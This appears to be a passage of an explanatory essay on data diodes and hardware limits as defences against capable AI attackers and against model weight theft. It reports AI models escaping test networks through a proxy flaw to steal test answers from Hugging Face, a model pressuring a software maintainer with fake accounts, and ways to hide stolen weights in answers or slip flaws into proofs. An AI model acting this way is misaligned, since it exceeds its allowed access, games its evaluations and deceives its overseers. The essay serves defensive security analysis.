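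The TFC FAQ likewise rules out using TFC as a server that answers requests automatically and compares building a secure one to putting a man on the sun. Anyone who wants to sell an AI model's answers while keeping its weights secret faces the same difficulty.

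## What changes when the attacker is a highly capable AI?

A more capable attacker does better at nearly every step of an attack on a network behind a data diode. It finds more flaws in the programs that read incoming data, plans better when no replies come back, deceives staff more convincingly and is more likely to notice a connection that the owner forgot. AI models improved quickly at several of these tasks in 2026. However capable it is, though, an attacker can't send data back over the link from the end that has no emitter, because the capacity in that direction is zero.

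### The Zero Energy test

The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

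The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of its protections, including a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the computers. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account.

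GPT-6.2 Astra did this in a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. Story and den Besten had warned that AI would expose organisations that were once not worth an expert's time, and costs this low make their warning more urgent.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's research report, states that the models ran without the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

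Zorz lists no hardware barrier among the protections. The network must have had a two-way path to the research division, because the models had to send something there and get the password back. The test is therefore evidence about how well software boundaries hold against AI, but it did not test a data diode.

The institute also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Specialists had designed this network to be secure, and government experts had reviewed it. A plant that has added equipment for thirty years probably has more such mistakes, including forgotten routes.

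Progress had already been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack that the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the estimated rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

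Software defences sometimes hold against a capable AI. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a trial in which a frontier model took over a deliberately exposed machine and extracted credentials from it, but could not reach the other machines. Those were protected by microsegmentation, which restricts the connections each computer will accept. The account comes from Zero Networks, which sells the microsegmentation product. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that the defence held against one model. A buyer would have to repeat the test for each new model and could not test against future models.

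### The work that intelligence improves

An attacker outside an inbound diode has to get in through a program that reads incoming data, so the most directly useful skill is finding software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, but later models might.

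An attacker who gets in through a flaw still has to work without replies. OPSWAT argues that AI-driven malware needs feedback to test and refine its actions, and that a diode removes that feedback. The Zero Energy results partly support this argument. The Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses and running experiments on the network, and experiments are useless to an attacker who cannot see the results. If an inbound diode had protected the network, the models could not have worked this way from outside.

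But an attacker could send the experimenter in as well. An AI model is a file, and an inbound diode will carry it. Suppose a small model has eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, each stored in four bits. Its size is

8 × 10⁹ × 4 bits = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits = 4 gigabytes

The home-made diode from Clark University carries 40 megabytes per second, so a 4-gigabyte AI model would cross it in 100 seconds. If an exploit then started the model on a computer with enough memory, the model could explore the network, see what worked and change its plans without contacting anyone. A model this small would be much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a transfer of that size might attract attention. In an AI company's data centre, however, the attacker might find a stronger model already installed.

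An inbound diode hampers attackers partly because they cannot see what is happening inside the network. A capable AI model running inside would remove much of that practical advantage, although it still could not send anything back. Behind an outbound diode, the same model would be more useful to a thief, because it could read the files, decide which ones mattered and send only those.

Staff are another target. In a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It paused its riskiest tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that it tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. The incident shows that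 a model can turn to social pressure without being told to, though it does not establish that AI is better than human fraudsters at deceiving people. An AI system can also write to a thousand employees as easily as to one, and if any of them agreed to plug in a temporary cable, that would be enough to bypass a site's diode.

The imaginary plant with 19 other routes shows how these improvements affect the value of a diode. Against a modest attacker, each of those routes had a 99% chance of being closed, and the firewall had a 70% chance of holding. Suppose these figures fall to 95% and 20% against a very capable AI.

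| | Modest attacker | Very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 19 other routes hold | 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83% | 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38% |
| Chance that the plant holds with a firewall | 58% | 8% |
| Chance that the plant holds with a perfect diode | 83% | 38% |

The plant with a diode is much less safe than before, but the diode now makes it about five times as likely to withstand an attack, where previously it made it less than 50% more likely. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. As attackers get better at defeating software, a sound diode becomes more valuable compared with a firewall, while the site as a whole becomes more dangerous to rely on.

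### Keeping a model's weights in

AI companies need to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. An inbound diode in front of the computers that hold the weights would stop them from leaving through that link, but it would also block the model's answers, which are what the company sells.

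Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They consider several measures necessary for SL5, including physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and special hardware that holds the weights but only lets users query the model. They also call for completely isolated networks for training and research, which need much fuller access to the weights. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centres relies more on one-way hardware, with data diodes as one of its main protections.

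A service that answers questions needs a link in each direction, but separate one-way links let the company restrict each direction differently. For example, the company can limit the incoming link to plain text of limited length and make the outgoing link slow.

The slow link is worth more than it may seem, because weights are huge and answers are short. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposes capping the total amount of data that can leave a data centre. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the data centre sends out ten million answers a day of 4,000 bytes each. That comes to 40 gigabytes a day. If the outgoing hardware can carry no more than this, malware that replaced every answer with a piece of the weights would need

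10¹² bytes ÷ (4 × 10¹⁰ bytes per day) = 25 days

Customers who received gibberish would complain long before then. Anthropic uses the same principle, and its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

If hardware enforces the cap, no attacker, however intelligent, can send more than 40 gigabytes a day, although this is a weaker guarantee than a diode's. But an intelligent attacker can reduce how much it needs to send. A better compression method might shrink the weights to a quarter of their size with little loss of ability, which would cut 25 days to about six. If 20 data centres hold copies of the same weights, an attacker inside all of them could take a different twentieth from each and finish in 30 hours. The cap therefore has to cover all the copies together.

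A careful attacker would hide the weights in answers that look normal. A model usually chooses each word partly at random from several plausible ones, and malware could use those choices to encode the stolen data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose recomputing answers on a second, trusted system to check whether the choices match what an honest server would have produced. The match is never perfect, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, their method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example above, the theft would take more than 13 years instead of 25 days.

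That would be ample protection for a terabyte, as long as the attacker has not also taken over the system that does the checking. It protects small secrets much less, such as passwords or a description of a valuable training method. No limit stops a competitor from asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers, because the company has agreed to let those answers out.

### Training without the internet

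An inbound diode, which lets data in but not out, is better suited to training an AI model than to selling its answers, because training needs a great deal of outside data and the results can stay inside until it ends. The diode that keeps thieves from taking the weights would also keep a misbehaving model from acting on the outside world.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reports that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. The company had paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Its strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

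Computers can have "no live internet access" because software rules block it or because the hardware for a connection is missing. The difference matters if a model finds a way past the software rules. An ordinary gigabit connection can carry about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, enough for the small AI model described above, and the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. With a sound inbound diode, there would be no outbound transfer to stop.

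An isolated training network has drawbacks, however. A model that is learning to search the web would have to practise on a stored copy. Poisoned training data would pass through the diode like any other data. Researchers also need to see how training is going, and once they read a model's output and act on it elsewhere, they become a return path. Unless the company intends to use the model only inside the network, somebody has to take the finished weights out, and the diode protects the outside world from the model only until that happens.

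The incident that made companies reconsider their test networks took place in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible. Dutta, in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, an article for OPSWAT, gives this account of what happened:

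1. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, with some of their safeguards off.
2. The test network had no general internet access, but the models could download software packages through a proxy that allowed only approved destinations.
3. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet.
4. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them.

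Dutta argues that diodes would have blocked the attack at every stage. The claim is convincing for the escape. A proxy that fetches packages on request has to send the requests out, which gives an attacker an outbound path to exploit. OpenAI could instead have copied all the approved packages into the test network beforehand through an inbound diode. Even if the models had then taken over every computer in the test, they could not have reached anything outside, as long as the network had no other connection.

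The rest of the claim is weaker. Dutta recommends keeping the original data in a protected zone and pushing approved copies out through a diode. This would stop an attacker from altering the originals. But the models were trying to read the answers, so stealing a copy would have been enough if it contained them. The break-in at Hugging Face also began with incoming data, which the company has to allow. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited flaws in the software that processed it. Hugging Face exists to accept datasets from strangers and give them to other people, so it cannot put a one-way link in front of that service.

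A better use of a diode would be to protect the answers from the models taking the test. The test network could send each model's work through an inbound diode to a separate grading computer that holds the answers. Even a model that took over the grading computer could not send the answers back through the diode. Researchers would read the scores at the grading computer. They would also have to treat whatever arrived there as hostile, because a model's output could compromise the software that processes it. OpenAI's new isolation rules also cover software exposed to this risk, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

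Other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, also reported that models had escaped from tests that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the voluntary guidance that US agencies issued in response. The guidance recommends technical controls on test networks and warns companies against relying only on other AI systems to watch the models. The president of the evaluation group METR had told Congress that companies were relying on such monitoring almost entirely. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against depending only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Unlike monitoring, a diode does not depend on detecting what the model is trying to do.

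### Can a proof bind a superintelligence?

The argument for data diodes is one case of a broader argument about AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, contend that people can control machines far more intelligent than themselves by relying on things that no intelligence can do, such as proving a false theorem or breaking the laws of physics. If engineers can prove that a system will never do some harmful thing, that guarantee holds however intelligent the AI is.

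The idea becomes more practical if people let an AI they do not trust write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. A short program can check the proof mechanically, even if finding it took genius. If the checker accepts the proof, people would not need to understand how the AI found it or what it intended. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware, with chips that detect tampering and run only programs that come with such proofs. They call this the only path that guarantees control of advanced AI.

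Critics answer that a proof covers a model of a system, and the real system may differ. Dickson argues that this makes strong guarantees about the physical world unrealistic (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024). Describing a real machine and its surroundings precisely enough for a proof would take detailed physics and a great many measurements, and the description could be out of date by the time it was complete.

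In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had proved important parts of them correct. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. They were caused by false assumptions, mostly about how the proved code interacted with unproved code. The attack on quantum key distribution also exploited a false assumption in the security proof, about how the detectors would behave.

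Defenders of proofs can reply that this is still progress. A team that has proved most of a system correct knows where the remaining mistakes must be, and can concentrate its tests there. The study by Fonseca and colleagues also supports this, because the bugs came from assumptions about only a small part of the software that the proofs relied on. Dickson also doubted that AI would soon make such proofs much easier, but that doubt has weakened because AI systems became far better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2026.

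Both sides agree that a superintelligence could not make a valid proof invalid, and that a proof cannot establish its own assumptions. They disagree about how much of the world engineers can describe accurately enough for a proof to be useful. That surely depends on the claim. Proving "This AI will never harm anyone" would require a definition of harm and a model of everybody the AI might affect. "Nothing the receiving side does can change the light that reaches the sender" concerns only a few parts in a box. The formal model of the Fox diode has two parties and one permitted direction of flow, so a person can read it and judge whether it is the right model.

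That kind of judgement becomes more important if an AI writes the proof. A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. An untrustworthy AI could leave one physical effect out of the model of a device, prove that the device is secure and later exploit the omission. People would have a reasonable chance of noticing the omission if the device were a light source, a fibre and a detector, but might never notice it in a chip with several billion transistors.

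An owner could use the same ability to test a diode before installing it, by giving a capable AI the circuit diagrams, a sample device and measuring equipment, and asking it to send a signal through the diode in the blocked direction. If the AI succeeded, the owner would learn which part to remove. If it failed, the diode might still be unsound, since a later AI might succeed.
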